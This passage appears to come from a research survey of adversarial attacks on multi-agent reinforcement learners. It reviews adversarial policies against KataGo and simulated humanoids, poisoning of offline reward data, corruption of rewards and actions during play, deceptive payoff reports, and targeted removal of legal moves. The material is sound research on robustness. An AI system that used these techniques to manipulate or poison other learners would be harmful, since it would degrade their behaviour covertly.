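The ability to influence how an opponent learns can also produce cooperation when both sides have it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents learned to reciprocate, scoring higher than pairs of LOLA agents. The outcome depended on how training began, so the researchers first paired the agents with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. By the time two M-FOS agents met, each had learned to influence a partner that adapts, and neither could profit from the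 other's passivity.

*Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a version of LOLA that anticipates changes in the other agent's actions instead of its policy parameters. In a comparison with a group of standard multi-agent algorithms, only this version solved the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another game, it needed much less computation than an earlier form of LOLA.

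There is less evidence from games larger than these. Lu and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 3×3 grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, each averages 0. M-FOS had to work from records of play instead of the other agent's parameters, but it still learned to shape naive learners and to reach mutually beneficial outcomes with copies of itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that M-FOS guided a naive learner towards cooperation in this game, although it had learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

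## How do strong trained agents lose to opponents built to beat them?

Developers often deploy a trained agent with its policy fixed. In safety-critical systems they do this deliberately, so that further training can't introduce faults after testing. Fixing the policy stops opponents from exploiting the agent's updates, but it also lets an adversary practise against the same policy for as long as it likes. Littman's challengers did this on a 4×5 football grid. Since 2019, researchers have trained adversaries against much stronger agents, including a Go program that plays far better than any human. In the experiments on simulated robots and Go, the opponents differed from those the agents had met in training, but the rules stayed the same, except for a changed win condition in simulated sumo wrestling.

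### Training against a frozen victim

The trained agent, called the victim, has a fixed policy, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP and can use any single-agent algorithm to search for a best response.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, applied this idea to agents controlled by neural networks. The procedure has four steps:

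1. Take a trained agent and switch off its learning.
2. Give the adversary a new network with random weights.
3. Let the two play many games, rewarding the adversary at the end of each game for a win and penalising it for a loss or draw.
4. Update only the adversary, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adversary acts, the victim responds, and the adversary sees what happens next. It never computes the transition probabilities of this MDP. In these experiments, it could observe the victim's actions in as many games as it needed but had no access to the victim's network weights.

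An adversary that stores its Q-values in a table would converge to a best response with enough experience. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, and a better adversary might win more often, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is robust.

### Humanoids that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four two-player games. Other researchers had trained these victims by self-play, in which agents practise against current or past versions of themselves or their training partners. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty and the other keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The other two are sumo wrestling, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each robot observes its own joints and contact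 forces, and the position of its opponent's joints.

The victims trained for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, and the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The goalkeeping adversary also won without standing up.

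These win rates show that the runner and its original blocker were not at an equilibrium. Ding measures a pair's distance from equilibrium by adding the two players' exploitabilities. For this runner and blocker, the sum is at least 39 percentage points, the amount the blocking side gained by switching to the adversary.

To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting position. They then replayed the games against the same opponents.

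| Runner | Original blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won because seeing its body position disrupted the runner's network, not because it physically blocked the runner. Extra information never has negative value for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but the runner would have done better in these games by ignoring what it saw, and it had no way to tell that.

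The victims could usually cope with odd behaviour unless training had optimised it against them. The researchers tested them against one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and both sumo games. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the adversary's success there.

The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In sumo, the victims had trained under a rule that made a fall before any contact a draw, but the researchers changed it so that a wrestler that fell first always lost. The adversary therefore couldn't win by lying down, and it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly in the version of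 sumo played by four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the victim's input, and the adversary's joints supply 24 numbers of that input in humanoid sumo but only 15 in the ant version. The comparison is weak evidence because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids were far from expert athletes, so they might have failed because of poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

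KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo improves on these guesses by searching a tree of possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked was already superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

The adversary had grey-box access to KataGo, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. This is a realistic assumption for a program that anyone can download. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that work against this particular opponent. An ordinary Go program's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does.

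An adversary with random weights would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn very slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final KataGo network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. The whole process took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

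The finished adversary, using 600 visits per move itself, achieved the following results.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against an opponent built to beat it. Go's minimax value is a 50% chance of winning when the players draw colours at random, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

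The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and an inexperienced member of the research team beat it. Wang and colleagues looked specifically for this pattern, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. They did so because an adversary that beat KataGo might otherwise have just been a better Go program.

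### The cyclic attack

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a large group of its own that forms a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds this loop from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group from move 20 and began encircling KataGo's stones around move 74. KataGo could have saved them until move 189, with moves that a person with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

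David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one or two stones to break the loop without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, although a competent player would see almost no difference.

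More search helps KataGo only up to a point. Of ten positions in which it had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an adversary trained against deeper search sets traps that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion.

Two other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

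The stronger evidence of transfer is that a person could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack, without computer help, to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on the server at the time. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used the attack against several leading programs. A person can't copy a long sequence of moves tuned to one network's quirks, so the adversary must have found a general strategy.

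Wang and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo adapts. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits.

We can't infer from these win rates how a Go program of 2026 would fare. KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022, and the newest network Wang and colleagues tested dates from May 2023.

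### The dispute over the passing attack

Before finding the cyclic attack, the researchers trained an adversary that won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo then passed, apparently because it rated its position as winning. The adversary passed too, ending the game, and won on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

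The result depends on the scoring rules. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones, and dead stones, which cannot avoid capture, stay on the board unless a player actually captures them. The adversary's scattered stones therefore cost KataGo most of its territory. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won under that convention. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to follow the human convention.

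Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo trained under a mixture of rules, with this version at least as common as any other, and it receives the current rules as an input. It therefore lost under rules it had been trained and configured to use. They also checked that passing caused the losses. When they barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost every game.

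The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, but the critics may still be right that it evaluated the position correctly and applied the wrong scoring convention. After its final move, KataGo predicted that it would win by an average of about 134 points, which would make sense if the adversary's scattered stones were removed from the board. The attack was also weak in practice. With only 8 visits of search, KataGo lost 15% of games to the standard version of the adversary, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

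The cyclic attack avoids this dispute because it captures a large group of stones during play, which is a severe loss under any scoring rules. Wang and colleagues found it by attacking the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early, but it worked just as well against the ordinary program, the one used for the results in the table above.

### Why strength did not bring robustness

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, which can find and exploit its weaknesses so that further training removes them. In zero-sum games, idealised versions of this process converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. They do so only in the limit, and any real training run stops long before that, so the trained agent can still be exploitable.

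Ding explains why approaching the limit can take so many steps. Several methods for finding equilibria treat each complete policy as a single move in a matrix game. A game with 100 states and three actions in each has 3^100 deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10^47. The number of steps that fictitious play needs can grow exponentially with the number of moves in the matrix. Double oracle, which repeatedly adds best responses to a growing set of policies, needs a number of steps that grows only linearly, but that can still be too many when the matrix is this large.

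Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, or about 14 billion positions at 250 moves per game, so the network has to generalise to nearly every position it might meet. It does this extremely well in positions that resemble its training games, but training doesn't test its evaluations of positions that rarely arise when it plays copies of itself.

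A player trying to win normally has no reason to give up most of the board to lure its opponent into forming a loop. Even if a loop appears by chance, both copies may misjudge it in the same way because they use the same network. If the attacking copy treats the looped group as safe, it won't try to capture it, and the defending copy never gets the loss that would correct the error. As Wang and colleagues point out, self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easily discovered, leaving those it is bad at finding.

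Training can also settle at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to its policy but a very different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even then, because the adversary starts from random weights and needn't resemble the opponents the victim trained against.

Ratings hide the problem because they are based on the assumption that strength is roughly transitive, meaning that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones. This assumption fails in rock, paper, scissors. It also fails in Go, where KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that most amateurs can beat, even though some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

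More training doesn't necessarily remove an agent's weaknesses. The final cyclic adversary did well against the last two of three successive versions of KataGo but much worse against the earliest and weakest one. As the passing adversary got better at beating the newest network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. These results suggest that each version has some weaknesses of its own.

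### Using exploiters as a test

If ratings can't reveal exploitability, training an exploiter against every finished policy is a more direct test. Ding's 2026 thesis does this in a chapter based on a 2022 paper. The chapter introduces Nash-DQN, which resembles minimax-Q but uses a neural network instead of a table.

Ding and his co-authors tested Nash-DQN and two earlier methods, which combine reinforcement learning with repeated best responses, on five two-player Atari games and a simple volleyball game. They froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. Nash-DQN was considerably harder to exploit than the earlier methods.

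The ranking is useful, but an exploiter's low score doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because the exploiter may have been too weak to find the policy's weaknesses. The games were also short, at most 300 steps, and the agents read the game's memory instead of the screen. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness until they trained an adversary to look for one.

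Another approach is to search for situations that a policy handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, a pre-trained agent for a football video game. Its method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. For each cell, it keeps the starting situation in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy, and it repeatedly alters these situations to find worse ones. This produces a map of weaknesses across the pitch, including poor handling of the offside rule, whereas an adversary trained only to win is not rewarded for finding more than one weakness.

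### Attacks from the sidelines

The adversaries in the humanoid games and in Go had to play against the victim. In open environments such as roads, an attacker may cause harm as a bystander. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained agents that take no part in the victim's task and influence the victim only through the surroundings they share. They kept every other agent's policy fixed.

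A bystander has two difficulties that a direct opponent doesn't. First, it may not know the victim's rewards, and it can't infer them from its own if the game isn't zero-sum. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded it for visible damage to the victim and visible delays to the victim's task. Second, the bystander sees only part of the environment, so a network with memory estimates the reward at each step from the bystander's sequence of observations.

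In four battle scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, the attack reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. In a driving simulator, the reduction was 80% on a motorway and 40% at an intersection. The estimated reward was important for these results. On one StarCraft map, training took 2 million episodes with it and 18 million with a conventional reward. The attack was easier when there were more adversarial agents and when the victims' own task was harder.

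These numbers are harder to interpret than those from Go. In a zero-sum game, a policy that does far worse than the minimax value must have a flaw. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for this reason and noted that in driving, which depends on cooperation, even an optimal policy may be exploitable. A car that brakes in front of others will delay any driver, however good. Showing that the victim's policy was at fault would require knowing how well the best possible driver could have done against the same bystander.

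The attack is also a borderline case between changing behaviour and changing the rules. If the victims trained among bystanders, an adversarial bystander only behaves differently from the ones in training. But if the attacker adds a new agent, the victims have to play a game with one more participant than they trained for, even though the physics and their own goals are the same.

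## What happens when an adversary alters the payoffs or removes legal moves?

KataGo's adversary had to win at Go under the rules KataGo had trained on. An adversary that controls the rules has an easier task, because it can change the reward for an outcome or remove the move the learner would otherwise choose. Someone who runs the platform, supplies the training data or decides which functions a program may call might have this kind of control.

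When an adversary alters the payoffs or removes legal moves, a learner may do badly because the new game is worth less to it, so that even perfect play would earn little. It may also play the new game poorly, perhaps after learning from false payoffs. Better training helps only with poor play, but experiments don't always distinguish the two causes.

### The cheapest change that moves an equilibrium

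In matching pennies, a small change is enough. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the opposite.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 from the column player if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. At the only equilibrium, both players flip a fair coin and each averages 0. Suppose an outside party raises the row player's payoff when it shows heads and the column player shows tails from −1 to 1.01, with the column player losing whatever the row player wins. Heads now gives the row player a higher payoff than tails whatever the column player does, so the row player always shows heads. The column player then loses 1 by showing heads or 1.01 by showing tails, so it shows heads too. This is the new game's only equilibrium, and the outside party created it by changing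 one entry in the payoff matrix by 2.01.

No adversary can do this with changes that total less than 2, because the column player will prefer heads only if the upper-right entry is higher than the upper-left one, and it starts out 2 lower. The adversary can close this gap by changing either entry or both. If it lowers the upper-left entry to 0 and raises the upper-right one to 0.01, the changes again total 2.01 and both players still settle on heads. They now average 0, as they did in the original game, so anyone monitoring only their average scores would see nothing unusual.

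Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, call this the game modification problem. In a zero-sum Markov game with payoffs R°, the adversary picks a target pair of policies (p, q) and looks for new payoffs R that solve

minimise ℓ(R, R°)

subject to three constraints:

- (p, q) is the only equilibrium of the game with payoffs R
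- the value of the game lies in a range the adversary has chosen
- every payoff lies between −b and b

Here ℓ measures the size of the change, for example the sum of the changes to individual entries. The transition probabilities stay the same. The target must be the only equilibrium so that players will reach it with any method that finds equilibria. Otherwise, they could settle on a different one.

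A target pair of strategies is the only equilibrium of a matrix game under two conditions. First, against the other player's strategy, every move a player uses must have the same payoff, and every other move must have a strictly lower one. Second, the payoffs for the moves in use must form an invertible system of equations, which rules out other mixtures that would also leave the players indifferent. Both players must therefore use the same number of moves in every state, so an adversary can't, for example, make "row always shows heads, column flips a coin" the only equilibrium.

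The invertibility condition makes the optimisation hard, so Wu and colleagues first solve the problem without it. The simplified problem has only linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. They then add a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target. This restores invertibility with probability 1 and barely changes the objective value. The method took about ten seconds on a laptop for games with 512 moves per player.

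The limit b on payoffs offers little protection. If every entry in matching pennies must stay between −1 and 1, the adversary can lower the upper-left entry from 1 to 0.99 and raise the upper-right one from −1 to 1, again changing the payoffs by a total of 2.01.

The cost also depends on when the adversary has to pay. It may pay once for editing a published payoff table, or it may have to cover the difference each time the players reach an altered outcome. In the second case the cost per round is

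Σ_ij p_i q_j |R_ij − R°_ij|

where p_i and q_j are the target probabilities of each move. In the first version of the matching pennies attack, the only altered entry is heads against tails, which the players never reach once they have settled on heads. The running cost is therefore zero. The adversary has promised a payment that it never has to make.

A game's designer can use the same method for good purposes. In a simplified version of the finger game Morra, the row player loses 1/12 per round on average. Wu and colleagues made the game fair by changing three of its four payoffs by less than 0.15 each. In a five-move version of rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy uses some moves three times as often as others. They tripled the stakes between two of the moves so that the optimal strategy was to play all five equally often, which is much easier for people to remember.

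If the payoffs really change, a learner that reaches the new equilibrium hasn't made a mistake. In the first altered version of matching pennies, the column player loses 1 per round and no policy can guarantee it a smaller loss, so a better learning algorithm would only reach this result sooner.

### Poisoning recorded data

An adversary can instead change only what the learners believe about the payoffs. Agents often train offline, on a fixed set of records of earlier games. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) study an attacker that edits the rewards in these records before two learners train on them. Each record holds a state, both players' moves and the reward. The attacker's penalty is the total amount by which it changes the rewards.

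Careful learners allow for error in their estimates by considering a range of games that fit the data, so the attacker has to make its target the only equilibrium in all of them. To do this, the attacker needs to know a margin of error around each estimated payoff that is wide enough to cover every game the learners might consider, but not their exact algorithm. With these margins, finding the smallest successful attack becomes a linear program.

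In one example, the records cover only the five outcomes of rock, paper, scissors in which at least one player chose rock. The attacker wants both players to choose rock every time.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1, changed to 0.01 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1, changed to −0.01 | no data | no data |
| **Scissors** | −1 | no data | no data |

In the edited records, rock narrowly beats paper, and rock against rock is the only equilibrium. The attack changes the rewards by a total of 2.02, while a simpler attack that sets the same rewards to their extreme values changes them by a total of 4.

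The learners lose nothing while they play each other, since rock against rock is a tie. But the actual rules haven't changed, so an opponent that knows them can win every round with paper. In this case the fault is in the learner's policy, and training on correct data would fix it.

The attack's cost per record stays about the same as the data set grows. Wu and colleagues tested matching pennies with random rewards, which were between 0 and 1 for matching and between −1 and 0 for failing to match. The average cost was 1.06 with one observation of each pair of moves, 9.09 with ten and 99.47 with a hundred. The total cost grows in proportion to the number of records because the attacker has to shift averages. A large data set therefore helps only if editing many records is harder or more conspicuous than editing a few.

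More data can even make the attack more certain to succeed, because it narrows the learners' margins of error. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if the records cover every outcome in which at least one player makes its target move and each margin is at most (b − ι)/4H, where b is the payoff limit, H is the number of steps in the game, and ι is how much worse the attacker wants every deviation to look. In a one-step game with payoffs between −1 and 1, margins of nearly 0.25 are small enough when ι is small. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so wider margins don't guarantee that a learner is safe.

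The attacker usually can't install a randomised equilibrium in this way. The probabilities in a mixed strategy depend on the exact payoffs, so if the learners consider even slightly different games plausible, those games will have different equilibria. This difficulty doesn't arise in the game modification problem, because the players receive the new payoffs exactly. The attacker's limitation could help a defender, since most games have mixed equilibria and a data set that favours one fixed move may look suspicious.

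### Corrupting rewards and actions during play

Online learners collect their own data, so an attacker has to interfere while they play. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) places the attacker between the agents and their environment. The attacker can replace an agent's action before the environment receives it and the reward before the agent receives it. The agents don't know the attacker exists.

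The attacker wants the agents to follow a target policy. Liu and Lai define the attacker's loss as the number of times an agent chooses an action outside that policy, and its cost as the number of replaced actions plus the total change in rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the agents almost always follow the target policy and the attacker almost never has to interfere.

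To keep its interference small, the attacker must leave the agents alone when they do what it wants. It can only make the alternatives look worse, which is sometimes impossible with only one channel of attack. In the following game, both agents always receive the same reward.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the attacker wants both players to defect and can only replace their actions. It can turn any pair of moves into another, but every pair pays at least 0.1, the payoff for mutual defection, so it can't make the alternatives worse than mutual defection. To make defection attractive, it would have to turn some mutual defections into better outcomes in a constant share of rounds, so the number of rounds it alters would grow in proportion to T.

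An attacker that can replace only rewards could solve this game by giving 0 to any agent that cooperates and 0.1 to any agent that defects. Each agent then does better to defect whatever the other does, and the attacker never has to change the reward for mutual defection. The attacker could always succeed if it could use any number, but a reward far outside the normal range would be easy to notice. Liu and Lai therefore require false rewards to stay between 0 and 1, like the real ones. Such an attacker can still have difficulty in other games because it can't control where an action leads. Liu and Lai show this with a two-step game in which the attacker wants the agents to defect throughout. Mutual defection in the first step gives a reward of 0.2, then leads to a bad state with probability 0.9 and a good state with probability 0.1. Defecting again gives a reward of 0.1 in the bad state and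 0.9 in the good one. Any other pair of first moves reverses the probabilities of reaching the two states.

If the agents defect in the first step, they can expect 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38 in total. If one of them cooperates instead and the attacker cuts the immediate reward to 0, they can still expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 from the second step. So the attacker would have to keep changing the rewards for defection itself, and its cost would again grow in proportion to T.

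The attack is simple when the attacker can change both rewards and actions. If an agent chooses its target action, the attacker does nothing. If it chooses another, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets that agent's reward to 0. Choosing another action therefore can't lead the agent to a better state, and it earns no reward. As long as the target action always gives a positive reward, it is the best choice whatever the other agents do. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not the game or the agents' algorithms.

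Suppose there are m agents, each with external regret of at most R(T) over T rounds, and let r_min be the smallest mean reward under the target policy. Liu and Lai prove that the attacker's expected loss is at most m R(T)/r_min and its expected cost is at most 2m R(T)/r_min. In the cooperation game, m is 2 and r_min is 0.1. If the regret bound were √T, the expected cost of an attack over a million rounds would be at most 40,000, or 0.04 per round. Each agent would earn 0.1 in nearly every round when it could have earned 1.

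These bounds mean that an attacker needs to intervene less against an agent with lower regret. Such an agent quickly drops actions that seem to give no reward, and the attacker has to intervene only when an agent tries one of them. A no-regret guarantee therefore offers little protection, because it is defined by the rewards the agent receives, which the attacker controls.

Liu and Lai's attacker can start without knowing which policy serves it best. It first explores the game by overriding all the agents' actions, and gives every agent a reward of 1 so that they learn nothing meanwhile. Against V-learning, a standard algorithm, the attacker's loss and attack cost over K episodes grow like K^(2/3). In a simulation with three robots that collect drink cans, it did almost as well as an attacker that knew its target policy from the start.

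An adversary that replaces an agent's action with one set by a fixed rule has the same effect as one that changes the transition probabilities, because the agent's choice no longer has the same results. These attacks depend on the agents not knowing that their actions or rewards have been altered. An agent that could compare the action it chose with the one its motors carried out would notice the substitution, and a trusted second record of rewards would reveal any that had been falsely reported as zero.

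### Lying about one's own payoffs

An opponent inside the game can lie about what it wants even if it has no access to anyone's data or rewards. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a victim that knows its own payoffs but has only a false report of the attacker's. The attacker knows both players' payoffs.

In their example, the victim chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

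| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The victim wants to play Up against Right and Down against Left. If it knows the true payoffs, it expects Left and plays Down, and the attacker gets 0. But if the attacker claims to prefer Right whatever the victim does, and the victim believes this, the victim plays Up. The attacker then plays Left and gets 5, and the victim gets 0 instead of the 1 it expected.

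The attacker gains more by lying than by committing honestly. If it had to commit to a mixture of Left and Right and keep to it, it could get at most 2.5, its Stackelberg value, by playing each half the time while the victim chooses Up. By lying, the attacker gets the victim to respond as it would to a commitment to Right, without having to play Right.

The victim's reasoning is sound given what it believes. The attack relies on the standard assumption that a rational player will use a dominant strategy if it has one, meaning a strategy that is best whatever the other player does. The attacker only has to invent payoffs that make one of its own actions look dominant. To find the best lie, it works out how the victim would respond to each of these actions, then computes its own best reply to that response. In a Markov game it repeats this in each state, working backwards from the last step.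 McMahan and colleagues prove that this method finds the best lie of this type in polynomial time, though there may be better lies that don't involve a dominant strategy.

A victim can protect itself by ignoring the claim. If it plays Up and Down with equal probability in the example, it averages 0.5 whatever the attacker does, which is half of what it would get from an honest opponent.

The paper contains no experiments. The attack suits a single encounter better than repeated play, because a victim that kept playing would see the attacker repeatedly choose Left after claiming to prefer Right. Once the victim counted the attacker's moves, as even fictitious play does, it would switch to Down. The attacker would then have to influence what the victim learns from play, which is a different and harder problem.

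### Taking away legal moves

An adversary can also remove some of the learner's options without changing the payoffs. A robot's motor may fail, a platform may withdraw a function, or a regulator may ban a strategy. In the preprint *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (May 2026) asks how much damage an adversary can do by choosing which moves to remove and when.

The adversary chooses a mask, which lists the moves that stay available in each information state. An information state is everything a player can see when choosing a move. In poker, this is the player's own card, any public card and the betting so far. The mask must leave at least one move, and in most of the experiments it removes exactly one from each state it affects. The victim keeps learning, unlike the frozen victims in Go, and chooses among the remaining moves without knowing that an adversary selected them.

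This gives an optimisation problem with two levels. If V(π, M) is the victim's expected reward with policy π under mask M, then

inner level: π_M = the policy that maximises V(π, M)

outer level: M* = the mask that minimises V(π_M, M)

The adversary searches for the mask that most reduces the victim's reward after the victim has adapted to it. Fully training the victim against every possible mask would take far too long, so Kujur alternates between training the victim for 500 games and having the adversary take one learning step towards masks that lower the victim's reward. This cycle happens 20 to 25 times. The victim's opponent is a copy of the same learning agent, but the mask applies only to the victim.

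The main experiments use Leduc poker, a small game with two rounds of betting and three moves. The standard version has six cards in three ranks, and Kujur made larger versions by adding ranks. The victim was a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a lookup table. The table shows the victim's average score per hand over five training runs.

| Ranks | Victim's information states | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal |
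|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the score with targeted removal was 4.8 times as bad as with random removal. The 95% confidence interval was ±0.15, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Kujur also points out that this ratio rises with the size of the game, from 2.2 to 4.8. Nearly all of the rise comes between the first two rows, mainly because random removal does less harm in the larger game. Targeted removal does about the same harm in all four. These results show the attack still works in larger games, but they are weak evidence that it keeps getting stronger.

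In Kujur's tests on the standard game, learned masks harmed a victim that used ordinary table-based Q-learning more than random masks that covered exactly as many states. With about 65 states masked on average, the victim scored −2.32 with learned masks and −1.03 with random ones. (The figure of 65 seems inconsistent with the "about 50" states Kujur lists for this game.) In another measurement, the learned mask restricted 66% of the victim's decisions and the random one 76%. The number of decisions affected therefore doesn't explain why random removal did less harm. The choice of states and moves matters, although the learned attack was not subtle, since it interfered with about two-thirds of the victim's decisions.

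The adversary in these experiments can see the victim's private card, which an outside party often couldn't. When Kujur limited it to the betting and the public card, the victim scored −1.71, compared with −2.30 when the adversary saw everything and −0.98 with random removal. The interval around −1.71 is wide, at ±0.58, but even without seeing the private card, the adversary did more damage than random removal.

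The effect also appears outside poker. In a game on a 5×5 grid, the victim tries to reach a goal while a predator tries to intercept it, and each can move in four directions or stay put. The victim averaged 0.70 without removal, 0.04 with random removal and −0.58 with targeted removal. Always removing "up" made no difference (0.71), because the victim found another route. The adversary hurt the victim by removing different moves in different places.

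A second grid game, in which two agents compete to collect resources, gave a much weaker result. Targeted removal lowered the victim's score by 0.13 and random removal by 0.10. Always removing "up" raised it by 0.32, which should be impossible with perfect play, because taking away a player's moves in a zero-sum game can't increase what that player can secure. The agents must have been far from optimal, so the 0.03 difference between targeted and random removal means very little.

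### Which moves are worth removing?

Suppose the adversary forces a particular move in one information state, h. To a first approximation, the victim loses

ρ(h) × [Q(h, best move) − Q(h, forced move)]

where ρ(h) is how often the state arises. A decision that comes up in 10% of hands and costs 2 chips when it goes wrong is worth 0.2 chips per hand to the adversary. One that comes up in half of all hands but costs only 0.1 is worth 0.05. This approximation ignores the effect of one removal on later decisions and any adjustment by the opponent, and Kujur presents it as an explanation of why targeting works rather than a full account.

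The evidence for it is mixed. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game with only six information states for the victim, Kujur measured how much choice different masks left, weighting each state by how often it arose. This measure correlated with the victim's reward at 0.77, and adding the difference in value between moves raised the correlation only to 0.81. When the adversary could mask three states, the victim's reward was −0.29 with states chosen by the formula, −0.22 with the learned mask and −0.19 with random masks. This order is as expected, but the confidence intervals overlap.

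Targeted removal didn't always hurt the victim more than random removal in Kuhn poker either. With one masked state, the learned adversary brought the victim down to −0.21, while random removal left it at −0.02. With four, random removal did more damage, bringing the victim down to −0.41, compared with −0.28 for the learned adversary. The adversary had trained over all the states and then kept only the removals it was most confident about, which are not necessarily the best combination of four.

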